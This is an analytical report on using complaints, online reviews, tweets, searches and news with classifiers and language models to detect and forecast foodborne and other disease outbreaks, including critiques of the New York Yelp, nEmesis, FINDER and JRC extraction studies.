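Investigators can sometimes trace an outbreak even when complaints blame the wrong establishment, as in a case from CDC's *Using Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems as an Effective Tool for Surveillance*. In early August 2018, four people independently reported stomach illness through Minnesota's web form, and each blamed a different establishment. Epidemiologists compared what they had eaten over four days and found that all four had eaten food from the same restaurant. The investigation eventually found 18 cases, including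 three people who tested positive for norovirus, and garden salad appeared to be the source of the illness. Five employees had recently been ill, and three had worked while sick.

At least three of those four complainants had blamed the wrong restaurant. If they had written Yelp reviews instead, software would have flagged four restaurants with one report each, and investigators would have had nothing to connect the reports.

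Reviewers also differ from typical diners. The Bronx and Staten Island have relatively few Yelp reviews, so software has less text to analyze there than in Manhattan. But online text can include reports from people whom complaint lines miss. Many restaurant customers in Las Vegas are visitors, and the local health district received only 15 complaints during the months when Sadilek and colleagues tested their system there.

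Some reports may be fake. A rival or a sacked employee could invent an illness, and the text alone would give a classifier little basis for rejecting it. *Supplementing Public Health Inspection via Social Media* describes Yelp's filters, which remove spam, reviews not based on personal experience, and reviews by people with few other reviews and few friends on the site. That last filter may also remove honest reviews by people who joined only to report an illness. Nobody seems to have measured how many illness reviews are fake. An interview is probably the best safeguard, since it is harder to invent a consistent account of who was at the dinner and what one ate over three days than to write a false review.

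### From 294,000 reviews to three outbreaks

New York's programme began after investigators of a restaurant outbreak noticed that customers had described illnesses on Yelp without telling the health department. Yelp agreed to supply a private feed of its reviews, and the department worked with Columbia University on software to sort them. *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (Harrison, Jorder and colleagues, 2014) describes the pilot, which ran from July 2012 to March 2013.

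The software gave each review three scores between 0 and 1, for whether it mentioned food poisoning in the right context, whether at least two people fell ill, and whether the symptoms began ten or more hours after the meal. The ten-hour rule favoured infections over toxins, which act faster. An epidemiologist then read every review whose scores averaged at least 0.5.

A review qualified for follow-up if it described a plausible foodborne illness in at least two people and the meal was undated or no more than four weeks old. The department made exceptions for a single diner with severe neurological symptoms or signs of scombroid poisoning (a reaction to spoiled fish), and for restaurants with several reports in one week. Staff messaged the reviewers through Yelp and asked for a telephone interview about the meal, the other diners and everything the reviewer had eaten in the three days before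 the symptoms.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reviews that the software screened | about 294,000 |
| Reviews flagged for an epidemiologist | 893 |
| Described an event consistent with foodborne illness | 499 |
| Recent or undated | 468 |
| Met the criteria for follow-up | 129 |
| Reviewers who gave an interview | 27 |
| Outbreaks | 3 |

The department counted an outbreak only if the people who fell ill lived in different households, had no other suspect meal in common and developed symptoms at about the same time. In December 2012, seven of nine people in one party fell ill, probably from a house salad. In January 2013, three of five fell ill after eating shrimp and lobster cannelloni, and in March all six members of a party fell ill after eating macaroni and cheese spring rolls. Nobody had reported any of these 16 illnesses to the department.

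The evidence for the three outbreaks is decent but not conclusive. The household rule makes it less likely that the diners had passed a virus around at home. Inspectors found problems at all three restaurants, including bare-hand contact with ready-to-eat food at two and live roaches at the third. But many restaurants have violations, and investigators could not identify a germ in any of the outbreaks. All 16 patients also belonged to the reviewers' own parties, so no second group of customers independently implicated any of the restaurants.

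Of the 893 flagged reviews, 394 were not about foodborne illness. A perfect classifier would have cut the epidemiologist's reading from 23 reviews a week to about 13, but it would not have produced any more interviews. The biggest loss of promising leads came at the interview step, where 102 of the 129 reviewers never gave one. The department sent its first message a median of eight days after the review, and reviewers had to log in to Yelp to see it. If the people who didn't respond had been like those who did, the department missed about 11 more outbreaks. That estimate is probably too high, because people with a dramatic story may be more willing to talk.

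More sensitive software might also have helped. The pilot's criteria were deliberately narrow, so the program could have missed real outbreaks among the 293,000 reviews that nobody read. A language model could search those reviews without relying on a few keywords, but it would give the epidemiologist more to read.

Yelp reviews revealed illnesses that the city's 311 information line had missed. Only 15 of the 468 recent or undated illnesses (3%) had also been reported to 311. But the Yelp reports were no more likely than 311 complaints to be related to an outbreak. Three of the 468 were (0.6%), compared with about 1% of the roughly 3,000 food poisoning complaints that 311 receives each year.

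### The New York programme since the pilot

The department had found ten outbreaks through Yelp since 2012 and added Twitter posts to the system in November 2016, according to a January 2018 report in Infection Control Today. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the department had investigated about 28,000 suspected complaints from all sources over the same period. Effland, Lawson and colleagues, who built the 2018 classifier, counted 8,523 complaints and ten outbreaks found through the Yelp system, or about one outbreak for every 850 complaints.

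The paper also helps explain the low yield. The classifier was much worse at recognising whether more than one person was ill, scoring only 66%, and investigators most need to know how many people were ill.

Columbia now retrieves Yelp reviews every day and runs them through the sentence-weighting neural network described earlier. Reviews that score above a threshold go to the health department, which evaluates them alongside its normal inspection work. The department does not appear to have published a newer count of outbreaks found this way.

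In October 2025 the Columbia team published *Investigating the Association Between Text-Based Indications of Foodborne Illness from Yelp Reviews*, which compares the network's scores with restaurant inspections. The researchers selected the 2023 reviews that the network rated at least 5% likely to describe illness. They averaged those probabilities within each census tract, a small area used for population statistics, and did the same with official inspection scores. They dropped tracts with fewer than three such reviews or fewer than two inspections, which left 725.

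The two averages were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03 (p = 0.36). The correlation was highest on Staten Island, at 0.22, but that figure is based on only 43 tracts and could easily be chance. In Manhattan and the Bronx it was slightly negative. Tracts with five or more restaurants that had received a C grade did not have significantly higher review scores than tracts with one or two.

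The researchers suggest that reviews and inspections capture complementary aspects of risk. They may be right, but the result would look the same if the reviews contained no information about kitchens. The method could also hide a real relationship, because one dirty restaurant has little effect on its neighbourhood's average and an inspection may take place months before or after the review. Averaging also ignores the number of reviews, so a tract with three reviews that scored 0.9 would look worse than a tract with a hundred that scored 0.8. The study is therefore weak evidence against using reviews to choose restaurants for inspection, and it did not examine outbreaks. The researchers plan to repeat the comparison for individual restaurants.

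Another reason not to expect a close match is that diners don't notice every hygiene problem. Farronato and Zervas's *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, which also compared Yelp reviews with New York inspections, found that reviews are informative about hygiene problems that customers experience directly but much less so about others. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026) gives pests, spoiled food and food temperature as examples of what reviews reveal. Diners are less likely to know that a cook has norovirus or hasn't washed their hands.

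An earlier, more optimistic study found that Yelp reviews could predict unhygienic restaurants in Seattle, but it used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, those with extremely high or low scores. Altenburger and Ho re-examined the finding in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* and showed that it was sensitive to this choice. A health department would need to rank the ordinary restaurants in between, which is much harder than telling the worst from the best.

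### Tweets, searches and surprise inspections

Three other American projects sent inspectors to individual restaurants soon after software flagged them. Their results are therefore better evidence about kitchens than the census-tract study, but all three projects counted hygiene violations, not outbreaks.

Foodborne Chicago began in March 2013. Its software looked for tweets from the Chicago area that contained the words "food poisoning", and staff replied to genuine cases with a link to a complaint form. *Health Department Use of Social Media to Identify Foodborne Illness* (Harris, Mansour and colleagues, 2014) reports that the software identified 2,241 tweets in ten months, of which staff judged 270 to be about a specific person's illness. The project received 193 complaint forms, but the team could link only 30 tweets directly to a form. Some of the other forms may have come from people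 who found the website on their own.

Inspectors visited 133 of the restaurants. They found at least one critical or serious violation in 37.6% of these inspections, compared with 37.2% of inspections that followed other complaints. Of the restaurants inspected, 15.8% failed outright, compared with 25.8% after other complaints, although more of them passed with conditions. The complaints found through Twitter were therefore about as useful as the usual ones, and the city may not otherwise have received some of them.

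nEmesis, tested in Las Vegas in early 2015, did not need anyone to fill in a form. Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues (2017), in *Deploying nEmesis*, explain how it worked:

1. The software collected tweets that carried a precise location and matched those sent within 50 metres of a restaurant to that restaurant.
2. It followed each of these users' tweets for the next five days, even if they left the city.
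3. A classifier scored the later tweets for signs of stomach illness.
4. The software ranked restaurants by the number of apparently ill customers, and a health official chose which ones to inspect.

The nEmesis classifier adds up fixed weights for words and short phrases. The team calls it a language model, but it is a much simpler program. "Stomach" had a weight of 1.76, "nausea" 1.09, and "tired of" −0.54. On a test set of 10,000 tweets, precision was 75% and sensitivity 96%. The system flagged about 12 tweets a day.

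For every restaurant that nEmesis flagged, an inspector also visited a similar one nearby without knowing which was which. The 142 inspections found an average of nine penalty points at flagged restaurants and six at the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). Eleven flagged restaurants received a grade of C or worse, compared with seven of the others. The researchers describe this as a 64% improvement, but the difference is only four restaurants. A chi-squared test on those counts, ignoring the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.3.

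The nEmesis researchers estimated that the system could prevent more than 9,000 illnesses a year in Las Vegas, which is hard to believe. They assumed that each additional restaurant with a poor grade would otherwise have caused an outbreak of average size, with 17.8 illnesses. That would mean preventing over 500 outbreaks a year, but the health district carried out only about seven foodborne illness investigations in the first three months of a typical year. Most restaurants with bad grades evidently do not cause a detectable outbreak.

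Google's system, FINDER, used searches instead of posts to calculate what proportion of a restaurant's visitors later searched for terms related to food poisoning. Its classifier used the search results and the pages people opened as well as the words they typed, and it scored an F1 of 74% against the judgement of doctors and other raters. Google used anonymised data from people who had agreed to share their location.

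Inspectors in Las Vegas and Chicago visited 132 restaurants flagged by FINDER in 2016 and 2017, without knowing which visits it had prompted. They rated 52.3% of these restaurants unsafe, about 2.1 times the 24.7% rate in all other inspections. Sadilek and colleagues describe the flagged restaurants as 3.1 times as likely to be unsafe, but that figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for city and type of restaurant. In Chicago, 52.1% of the restaurants FINDER flagged were rated unsafe, compared with 39.4% of those inspected because of complaints.

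| System | What it used | Inspections it prompted | Share with serious problems | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne Chicago | Tweets and a web form | 133 | 37.6% | 37.2% (other complaints) |
| nEmesis | Tweets from customers | 71 | 15.5% | 9.9% (similar restaurants nearby) |
| FINDER | Searches and location histories | 132 | 52.3% | 24.7% (all other inspections) |

Each project defined a serious problem differently, so the figures can be compared only within each row. FINDER has the strongest result, perhaps because it combined weak evidence from many customers and did not depend on anyone's opinion about which meal made them sick. A health department could not easily copy it, because it needs the search and location records of a company like Google.

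### Direct complaints

Reviews look less impressive beside the older practice of asking the public to report illness. In a survey of US local health departments from around 2010, 81% said they used a complaint system, and departments attributed 69% of the outbreaks detected in the previous year to complaints. *Recent Use of Novel Data Streams During Foodborne Illness Cluster Investigations*, by Bazaco and colleagues at the FDA and CDC (2025), cites this survey along with state assessments that attributed 79% of detected outbreaks in Minnesota and 80% in Rhode Island to complaints. Minnesota's figure for 2018 was 60%.

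These percentages are compatible with New York's finding that only about 1% of complaints to 311 are related to an outbreak. Complaint systems can find most of the outbreaks that a department detects even though nearly every complaint fails to lead to one. The percentages also leave out outbreaks that nobody detected, so they do not measure sensitivity.

A complaint is more useful than a review mainly because staff can ask questions. Minnesota's complaint form collects contact details, the names of other diners and a history of recent meals. People there typically complain less than a day after their symptoms begin, whereas staff in New York first contacted reviewers a median of eight days after the review.

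Two complaints can be enough to lead investigators to a real outbreak. In 2018 a customer of a Nashville restaurant reported being ill, and within a day the health department heard about three more sick customers. Investigators linked the illnesses to undercooked eggs in a gnocchi dish and traced the eggs to a farm in Alabama. The outbreak covered several states and led to a recall. Tennessee alone had 25 laboratory-confirmed cases of *Salmonella* and 14 probable ones.

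It is harder to automate this kind of detection by counting calls. Li (2010), in *Foodborne Disease Surveillance*, a University of Minnesota dissertation, tested an algorithm that flagged weeks with unusually many complaints in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis. It used the cumulative sum method, which in its usual form keeps a running total of the excess over the expected number:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − *eₜ* − *k*)

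Here *xₜ* is the number of complaints in week *t*, *eₜ* is the number expected and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The algorithm raises an alert when the running total *S* passes a threshold. Suppose the county expects 10 complaints a week, the allowance is 2 and the threshold is 5. Two successive weeks with 15 complaints each would bring *S* to 3 and then 6, so the alert would come in the second week.

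At the lower of two thresholds, Li's algorithm detected 6 of 17 outbreaks. Five were norovirus outbreaks and one was a large multistate outbreak of *Salmonella*. Li reports a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 81%. Six of 17 would be 35%, so Li probably counted weeks instead of outbreaks. For norovirus alone, sensitivity was 63% and specificity was 84%.

A specificity of 81% means a false alarm in nearly one in five weeks without an outbreak. The algorithm detected every outbreak that had come to light through several separate complaints. But it counts calls, so one caller who reports that eight people fell ill after a party adds only one to the weekly total. It will usually miss such an outbreak, which an epidemiologist would recognise immediately.

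A language model could in principle read the complaints, extract the restaurants, dates and numbers of people ill, and look for overlaps like the one in Minnesota. Complaint records suit this better than reviews because they often include food histories. Ordinary database software could do much of this matching where a form already has separate boxes for each restaurant. Li found that departments with electronic databases seemed better at detecting outbreaks among their complaints.

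### When the FDA followed up online complaints

Local departments mostly deal with restaurants, while the FDA deals with products sold across many states. Bazaco describes three investigations in 2022 that began with or drew on online reports, some of them from a private website where people report suspected food poisoning.

The largest concerned a breakfast cereal. On 1 April, the New York Post reported that at least 139 people had said on the private website that they had vomiting and diarrhoea after eating it. The FDA had received one consumer complaint about the cereal in the ten months before the article, and 119 in the weeks after it. The private website eventually collected 6,272 reports. The FDA and Michigan officials inspected manufacturers and suppliers, and laboratories tested the cereal, the factories and samples from patients. They found no cause, and the FDA concluded that this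 was not a microbial outbreak related to the cereal.

A classifier could have correctly labelled nearly all of those reports as descriptions of illness. Many of the people may well have been ill, since stomach illness and eating cereal are both common, and news coverage prompts people to connect the two. A sudden rise in reports can therefore reflect publicity instead of contamination, and software that treats each report as independent evidence would assign contamination a higher probability as the story spread.

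The second investigation began when the private website told the FDA about an unusual number of complaints about one retailer's ketogenic shakes. The website received 34 complaints, and FDA staff found 54 more on the retailer's own site. The FDA's systems had only six, which would not normally have led to an investigation. For comparison, staff looked for complaints about a nearly identical shake from another manufacturer and found one. Tests detected no toxin or undeclared ingredient, and the investigators suspected that some customers could not tolerate a listed ingredient. The retailer had already stopped distributing the shakes because of bad reviews, and it withdrew its remaining stock after hearing from the FDA.

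Comparing the product with a similar one helps to separate a real excess of complaints from the number that any popular product would attract, but it does not prove the cause.

The third case was the lentil and leek crumbles described earlier. By October 2022 the agency had 393 reports from 39 states, including 133 hospitalisations. Online reports played a smaller part in this case because only seven complaints on the private website mentioned the crumbles. Staff mainly used the site to check other products, and the lack of similar complaints helped them rule those out. In 2024 the FDA announced that tara flour, one of the ingredients, was an unapproved food additive, although laboratory tests had never confirmed what made people ill.

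Many of the online reports lacked details that investigators needed, such as lot numbers, the date of the first symptoms or a way to contact the writer. Staff had to extract information from reviews by hand. Bazaco found no record of federal agencies using such sources systematically, and suggested that language-processing tools may help in the future.

### The FDA's newer software

The FDA has since acquired more software that can process this kind of text, but it has not shown that any of it finds outbreaks. One such tool, WILEE, comes from the agency's office for food additives. *Warp Intelligent Learning Engine (WILEE)*, a 2023 presentation by Kwegyir-Afful and Farrell, describes how the tool estimates whether a document is relevant, extracts the names of substances and hazards, looks for unusual changes in how often they appear, and ranks the results by risk. It is meant to help the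 office anticipate industry trends and possible problems with ingredients. A tool like this might have drawn attention to tara flour, but it would be much less suited to spotting a contaminated batch of lettuce. The presentation gave no figures for how many of WILEE's signals proved correct.

Elsa is a language model assistant that the FDA introduced for its staff in June 2025. The agency listed summarising adverse event reports among its uses. An adverse event is any harm that someone experiences after using a product, whether or not the product caused it. Summarising reports could save time, but there seem to be no published tests of whether Elsa helps staff notice foodborne outbreaks.

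The largest change is the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the FDA launched in March 2026 to replace seven databases that handled about six million reports a year on drugs, devices, foods and other products. The agency planned to add human food complaints by the end of May. Bazaco notes that related complaints may go unnoticed when they arrive through different channels, and a single system could help with this.

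The FDA says that AEMS uses AI to digitise reports and black out private information. BriefGlance's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Overhaul National Safety Monitoring System* (2026) makes broader claims, relying heavily on the supplier, ThinkTrends. It describes software that reads emails, faxes and handwritten forms, extracts the important details and puts them in a standard format so that the system can flag possible problems almost immediately. The article cites a 3,000% rise in user activity during a pilot but gives no error rate for the extraction and no count of problems found.

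Better data entry would not settle whether a product caused an illness. The FDA warns that AEMS contains duplicate and incomplete reports, and that the information in the reports is unverified. It also says that a report does not establish causation and that the reports cannot show how often a problem occurs.

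## Can language models spot outbreaks in the news and forecast their course?

Language models can turn news reports into usable records of what the disease is, where it is and when it started, though they identify the country much more accurately than the number of cases. Nobody seems to have published a test showing that they help an agency detect outbreaks sooner than its existing methods do. In a comparison covering 79 diseases, a language model's forecasts were about as accurate as those of older statistical methods. Most of this research deals with diseases such as avian influenza, Ebola and MERS, and almost none with foodborne illness, so the results may not apply to contaminated food.

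### From article to alert

Suppose a local newspaper reports that 14 pupils were vomiting after a school lunch. Two websites copy the article, and the next day a television station puts the number at 21. An event-based surveillance system would handle these four reports in seven steps:

1. **Collect.** Software gathers articles from news sites, search feeds and official notices. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads a large shared system for this, described in WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*.
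2. **Filter.** The system discards articles that contain words such as "outbreak" or "poisoning" but are not about disease.
3. **Remove duplicates.** It drops the two copied articles.
4. **Extract.** It records the disease (here unknown), the place, the date and the number of people ill.
5. **Group.** It links the television report to the newspaper article and treats 21 as an update, not as 21 more cases.
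6. **Summarise.** It writes a short account of the event.
7. **Hand over.** An analyst reads the summary and decides whether to call the local health authority.

Language models now do much of the work of filtering news articles, extracting details and summarising them, and their output helps to group related articles. *EpiGator* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses them for all of these tasks. A keyword search removes clearly irrelevant articles, and a fine-tuned model then selects those relevant to current outbreaks. The system prompts a language model to extract the details, puts them in a standard form so that it can group related articles, and uses a language model to summarise each group. The researchers tested the whole system by comparing its results with outbreak reports by medical specialists. Their stated aim was to make such systems cheaper to build and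 maintain, rather than to find outbreaks earlier.

CDC's NewsScape tool uses language models to extract key information from news stories. According to CDC's *Using AI To Improve Public Health Efficiency and Response Readiness*, the tool can process about 8,000 articles a day and "could increase" the agency's ability to monitor threats. The figure comes from unpublished CDC studies and measures only capacity. CDC gives no error rate for NewsScape and no count of outbreaks it has helped find.

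European agencies are also replacing their tools. *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), describes Epi+, a multilingual event-based platform that nine pilot countries will start using in 2027. The Brussels Times' *New EU disease-tracking tool scans social media to identify outbreaks* (2026) reports that ECDC also has a new tool, episomer, which collects posts from Bluesky and monitors them by topic and keyword.

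Detection can speed up for reasons unrelated to language models. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of WHO's Africa office credits epidemic intelligence with cutting detection time from seven days to two. The term covers the whole practice of gathering and assessing reports of health threats, including the staff who do it, so the improvement is little evidence of any one tool's effect.

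### The Joint Research Centre's extraction tests

The most detailed accuracy figures for the extraction step come from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Its first tests, reported in *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models* (Consoli, Markov and colleagues, 2024), used outbreak reports from ProMED, where specialists have posted and discussed such reports since 1994, and from Disease Outbreak News, a WHO series that began in 1996.

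Experts had already annotated 171 of these reports with the disease, country, date and number of confirmed cases. The researchers compared seven language models with EpiTator, an older program that finds every disease, place, date and count in a text and keeps the most frequently mentioned one of each. That rule can fail, for example when a report on a new outbreak keeps referring to an old one. Most of the language models beat EpiTator by a wide margin, but two of the weaker ones did worse than EpiTator. GPT-4 was the best overall. Giving it three worked examples helped on some fields but not on others.

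The centre then used this method to build a public database, which Consoli, Coletti and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph extracted from the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*. A knowledge graph stores facts as linked pairs, such as an outbreak and the country where it happened. Every night, three open models process any new WHO reports. If a report is longer than about 6,000 words, the system first splits it and summarises the pieces. Each model then fills in the same form, with instructions to write "None" where information is missing.

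The system combines the three answers by majority vote for each field. If the models extract 15, 17 and 15 cases, it records 15. Names are harder to compare because different names, such as "dengue" and "breakbone fever", can refer to the same disease. The system therefore checks for similar spelling, looks up synonyms, and uses another model to score how close two terms are in meaning. It treats a score above 0.8 (out of 1) as a match.

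| Field | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 score, three models voting | F1 score, best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 98.8% | 93.1% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Date | 92.8% | 81.3% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Disease | 79.4% | 98.8% | 85.1% | 84.2% |
| Confirmed cases | 78.8% | 59.1% | 65.8% | 65.3% |

The published F1 scores for disease and confirmed cases are slightly lower than the 88.0% and 67.5% implied by the published precision and sensitivity, so one set of figures probably contains an error.

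Voting beat the best single model by less than one percentage point on every field, or one or two of the 171 reports. One likely reason the gain was so small is that two of the three models, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca and Zephyr-7B-Beta, are versions of the same underlying model. They may make the same mistakes, and together they can outvote the third, Llama-3-70B, which is ten times larger. The main advantage of voting is that three free models matched or beat GPT-4 without its cost and usage limits.

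The model is weakest at extracting case counts, which matter a great deal to an analyst deciding how urgent an event is. Part of the difficulty may be that outbreak reports often give several numbers, such as suspected cases, confirmed cases, new cases this week and the total since January. The prompt may also have caused errors, because the printed version instructs the model to find the number of deaths and label it "cases". This could be a misprint, since the published example gives both numbers correctly. The researchers could not test how well the model extracts death counts, because the annotators had not recorded them, but they expect the model to be about as accurate as it is for cases. If so, the database would miss roughly four in ten death counts.

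A separate check compared the database's yearly MERS cases in Saudi Arabia with WHO's confirmed totals. The two rose and fell together, but the slope of the line relating them had a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.62, where a perfect match would be 1. Consoli and colleagues suggest that early WHO reports included unconfirmed cases. Leaving out 2013, the first year of the epidemic in these data, raised the interval only to 0.30 to 0.69. The mismatch may also arise because successive reports repeat running totals, so adding them up counts the same patients more than once. The database is accurate enough to show when an epidemic grew, but not how large it was.

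None of this is outbreak detection, because WHO publishes a report after it has learned of an event. Its staff also write in careful, fairly standard English, and the models would probably do worse on local news, which is messier.

The Joint Research Centre's technical report *The Digital Health Perspectives* (July 2026) sums up two years of work. It also describes models fine-tuned for extraction, and prototypes that retrieve passages from outbreak reports and use them to write an account of how a threat developed. The problems it lists include invented information, reasoning that users cannot inspect and slow adaptation to new knowledge. The centre's summary *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026) calls the research exploratory. It reports that the tools can bring scattered information together faster than manual review, but that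 human oversight is essential before anyone uses them in real surveillance.

### Avian influenza in the news

*Media-Derived Epidemic Intelligence for Avian Influenza*, by Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues, comes closer to real conditions because it used ordinary news in many languages and compared it with official records. The team collected 85,381 articles about 28 European countries from January 2021 to January 2026. They prompted a language model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to discard irrelevant articles and extract details from the rest. The model kept 43,416 articles, about half.

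Measured against an expert's annotations of 400 articles, the model's F1 score was 88% for the date of the event, 87% for the country and 85% for relevance, but 67% for the type of event, 62% for the species and 61% for the city and region. As with the WHO reports, the model was reliable about the country but much less reliable about details an investigator would need.

One French article in the study's sample output described how bird flu had raised the price of animal feed for a charity in the town of Grimaud. The model labelled it a warning about wild birds, with an urgency of 3 out of 10. The prompt offered three types of event (deaths of wild birds, infections on farms and changes in policy), and a story about prices fits none of them. A fixed list stops a model from inventing categories, but it can also lead the model to put an irrelevant article in a category that triggers concern.

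Paudyal and colleagues report that news preceded official notifications by a median of 13 days in France and 14 days in Germany. This overstates the warning an agency would have had, because they measured from the event date extracted from the article, not the date the article was published. If birds died on 1 March, a newspaper reported it on 12 March and the authorities gave notice on 14 March, the lead would be recorded as 13 days, although a reader of the newspaper would have had only two days' warning. The researchers also counted only matches in which the event date was no later than the notification date. The result mainly shows that official notices appear about two weeks after the first infections.

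News coverage was also incomplete. In animal health, an outbreak can be a single infected farm, and official lists had 3,024 outbreaks in France and 4,685 in Germany. The researchers found 365 matches in France and 908 in Germany. If each match were a different outbreak, the news would have covered about 12% of the French outbreaks and 19% of the German ones. *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* (2026) describes a reference dataset for measuring how early such systems detect outbreaks. If studies used the same dataset, their claims about lead time would be easier to compare.

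### Why the base rate mattered so much

Paudyal and colleagues also tried to predict whether an outbreak would occur in the following week. They trained statistical models on data up to 2023 and tested them on later weeks. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen outbreak week higher than a randomly chosen quiet week. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

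The best AUC was 0.63 for France as a whole, 0.70 for Germany as a whole and 0.77 for small German districts. Despite the higher AUC, the district predictions would be far less useful in practice because district outbreaks are rare. Germany as a whole had an outbreak in 79.5% of weeks, while each of its 1,409 districts had one in only 0.91%. If a system had a sensitivity and a specificity of 70% at both levels, about 90% of its national alerts would be correct, though predicting an outbreak every week would be right almost 80% of the time. In a typical week, about 13 districts would have an outbreak. The system would flag 9 of them, along with about 419 others, so about 2% of its district alerts would be correct.

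The stage of the epidemic mattered too. The country-level AUC for Germany was 0.85 in 2023, a lull between waves, compared with 0.68 for the same type of model from 2024 onwards. It was impossible to calculate for 2022 because Germany had an outbreak every week.

The researchers conclude that geographical scale, base rate and epidemic phase appear to affect performance more than the choice of model, meaning the statistical method that made the prediction. This is plausible, but the choice of method still made a difference in the German districts, where logistic regression scored 0.77 and two methods based on decision trees scored 0.64. The researchers tested only one language model, so the study cannot show whether a better one would help.

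The language model may have been most useful for discarding irrelevant articles and mapping the rest. In the German districts, simply counting relevant articles gave an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.772 with the model's ratings of urgency and event type. At the national level, the urgency ratings raised the AUC for Germany from 0.677 to 0.718 but did not help in France.

### Teams of models

Some researchers propose having several language models work together as "agents", programs that can plan steps and use tools such as databases. In *ARIES*, by Wattamwar and Akwafuo (2026), a manager model splits a user's question into parts and passes them to three other models, which search medical papers, CDC statistics and WHO's Disease Outbreak News. The manager then looks for contradictions, such as a low official risk rating alongside a rise in deaths, and writes a briefing.

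ARIES is best treated as a proposal, because Wattamwar and Akwafuo tested it on one question about mpox and compared versions only by answer length and number of sources. With GPT-4o in every role, the system wrote 323 words and listed three sources, which in one output were placeholders without links. With GPT-5.1 as the manager and o3 in the other roles, it wrote 2,962 words and listed 20 sources. Wattamwar and Akwafuo prefer the longer answer but report no check of whether either was correct. They also claim that the system works faster and cross-checks sources better than people can, but they didn't compare it with any epidemiologist. ARIES searches published papers and official data, so it could help someone catch up on a known outbreak but would be poorly suited to discovering a new one.

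### Forecasting case counts

Once an agency knows about a disease, it may want to forecast the number of cases. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's forecasts in *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, using monthly counts for 32 diseases in China and 47 in the United States. China's data included deaths as well as cases, so there were 111 forecasting tasks in total.

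For each task, the researchers trained the models on the first 60% of the months, adjusted them on the next 20%, and tested them on the last 20%, which was 40 months for China and 20 for the United States. They fine-tuned the language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, separately for every task. They gave it short Chinese sentences meaning, for example, "the number of plague cases in January 2009", and replaced its usual text output with a single number.

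They compared it with six other methods:

- ARIMA predicts from past values and past errors.
- ETS, or exponential smoothing, gives recent months more weight.
- TGARCH and EGARCH are designed to model how much a series fluctuates.
- XGBoost combines many decision trees.
- LSTM is a type of neural network for sequences.

Three measures compare each forecast *ŷₜ* with the true count *yₜ* over *n* months:

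- Mean absolute error (MAE) = Σ|*yₜ* − *ŷₜ*| / *n*
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) = √(Σ(*yₜ* − *ŷₜ*)² / *n*)
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) = 100 × Σ(|*yₜ* − *ŷₜ*| / *yₜ*) / *n*

If the true counts are 100 and 200 and the forecasts are 120 and 140, the errors are 20 and 60. The MAE is then 40 cases and the MAPE is 25%. The RMSE is about 45 cases, higher than the MAE because squaring gives the larger error more weight.

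The results for intestinal infections are the most relevant to food. The table gives the median error across those diseases for monthly cases.

| Method | MAE (cases) | RMSE (cases) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 385 | 464 | 39.1% |
| TGARCH | 404 | 566 | 36.7% |
| EGARCH | 426 | 573 | 43.1% |
| ARIMA | 459 | 581 | 37.0% |
| LSTM | 477 | 559 | 41.3% |
| ETS | 493 | 623 | 39.9% |
| XGBoost | 642 | 643 | 39.6% |

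The language model had the smallest errors when measured in number of cases, but not when measured as percentages. It had the best average rank across all 111 tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only against XGBoost. For blood-borne infections, it did significantly worse than ETS and XGBoost, and its typical error was almost twice that of the best alternative. In the American data, no two methods differed significantly.

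For intestinal infections, the language model ranked significantly higher than only TGARCH and EGARCH. Both were weak baselines because the researchers had set them to assume a constant average, which in practice means predicting the same count every month. The advantage over TGARCH was no longer significant when the researchers removed the language model's extra inputs for year and month.

The language model's training data might also have included the counts it was tested on, because its developers trained it on an enormous amount of online text and both governments publish these figures. To test this, Wu and colleagues asked the model, before any fine-tuning, for the count in each test month. Its median error was more than a million cases, which is good evidence that it had not memorised the tables in a form it could recite. This doesn't rule out vaguer knowledge that fine-tuning might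 bring out, such as which diseases surged after China lifted its Covid restrictions. A cleaner test would use only months after the model's release, but Qwen 2.5 came out in September 2024, so this study would have just five months of Chinese data left and none from the United States.

Even with a better score, this model would not be an outbreak detector. The researchers excluded some diseases because frequent outbreaks made their counts too erratic to model. They also made each forecast once for the whole test period, without updating it as new counts came in. The example sentence contains a date, a disease and an outcome but no recent case numbers, so the model seems mainly to learn how counts vary with the calendar. That could help an agency plan for a typical summer rise in *Salmonella*, but it would not warn of an outbreak caused by a contaminated batch of eggs. News reports might supply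 the missing information, and Wu and colleagues suggest adding such text to the input, but they have not tested this.

### Adding decisions to the system

In *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, March 2026), Yang, Shan and colleagues divide existing epidemic intelligence into surveillance, risk evaluation and early warning. They argue that detecting and forecasting outbreaks are not enough, and propose a fourth part, decision support, in which AI agents recommend what to do.

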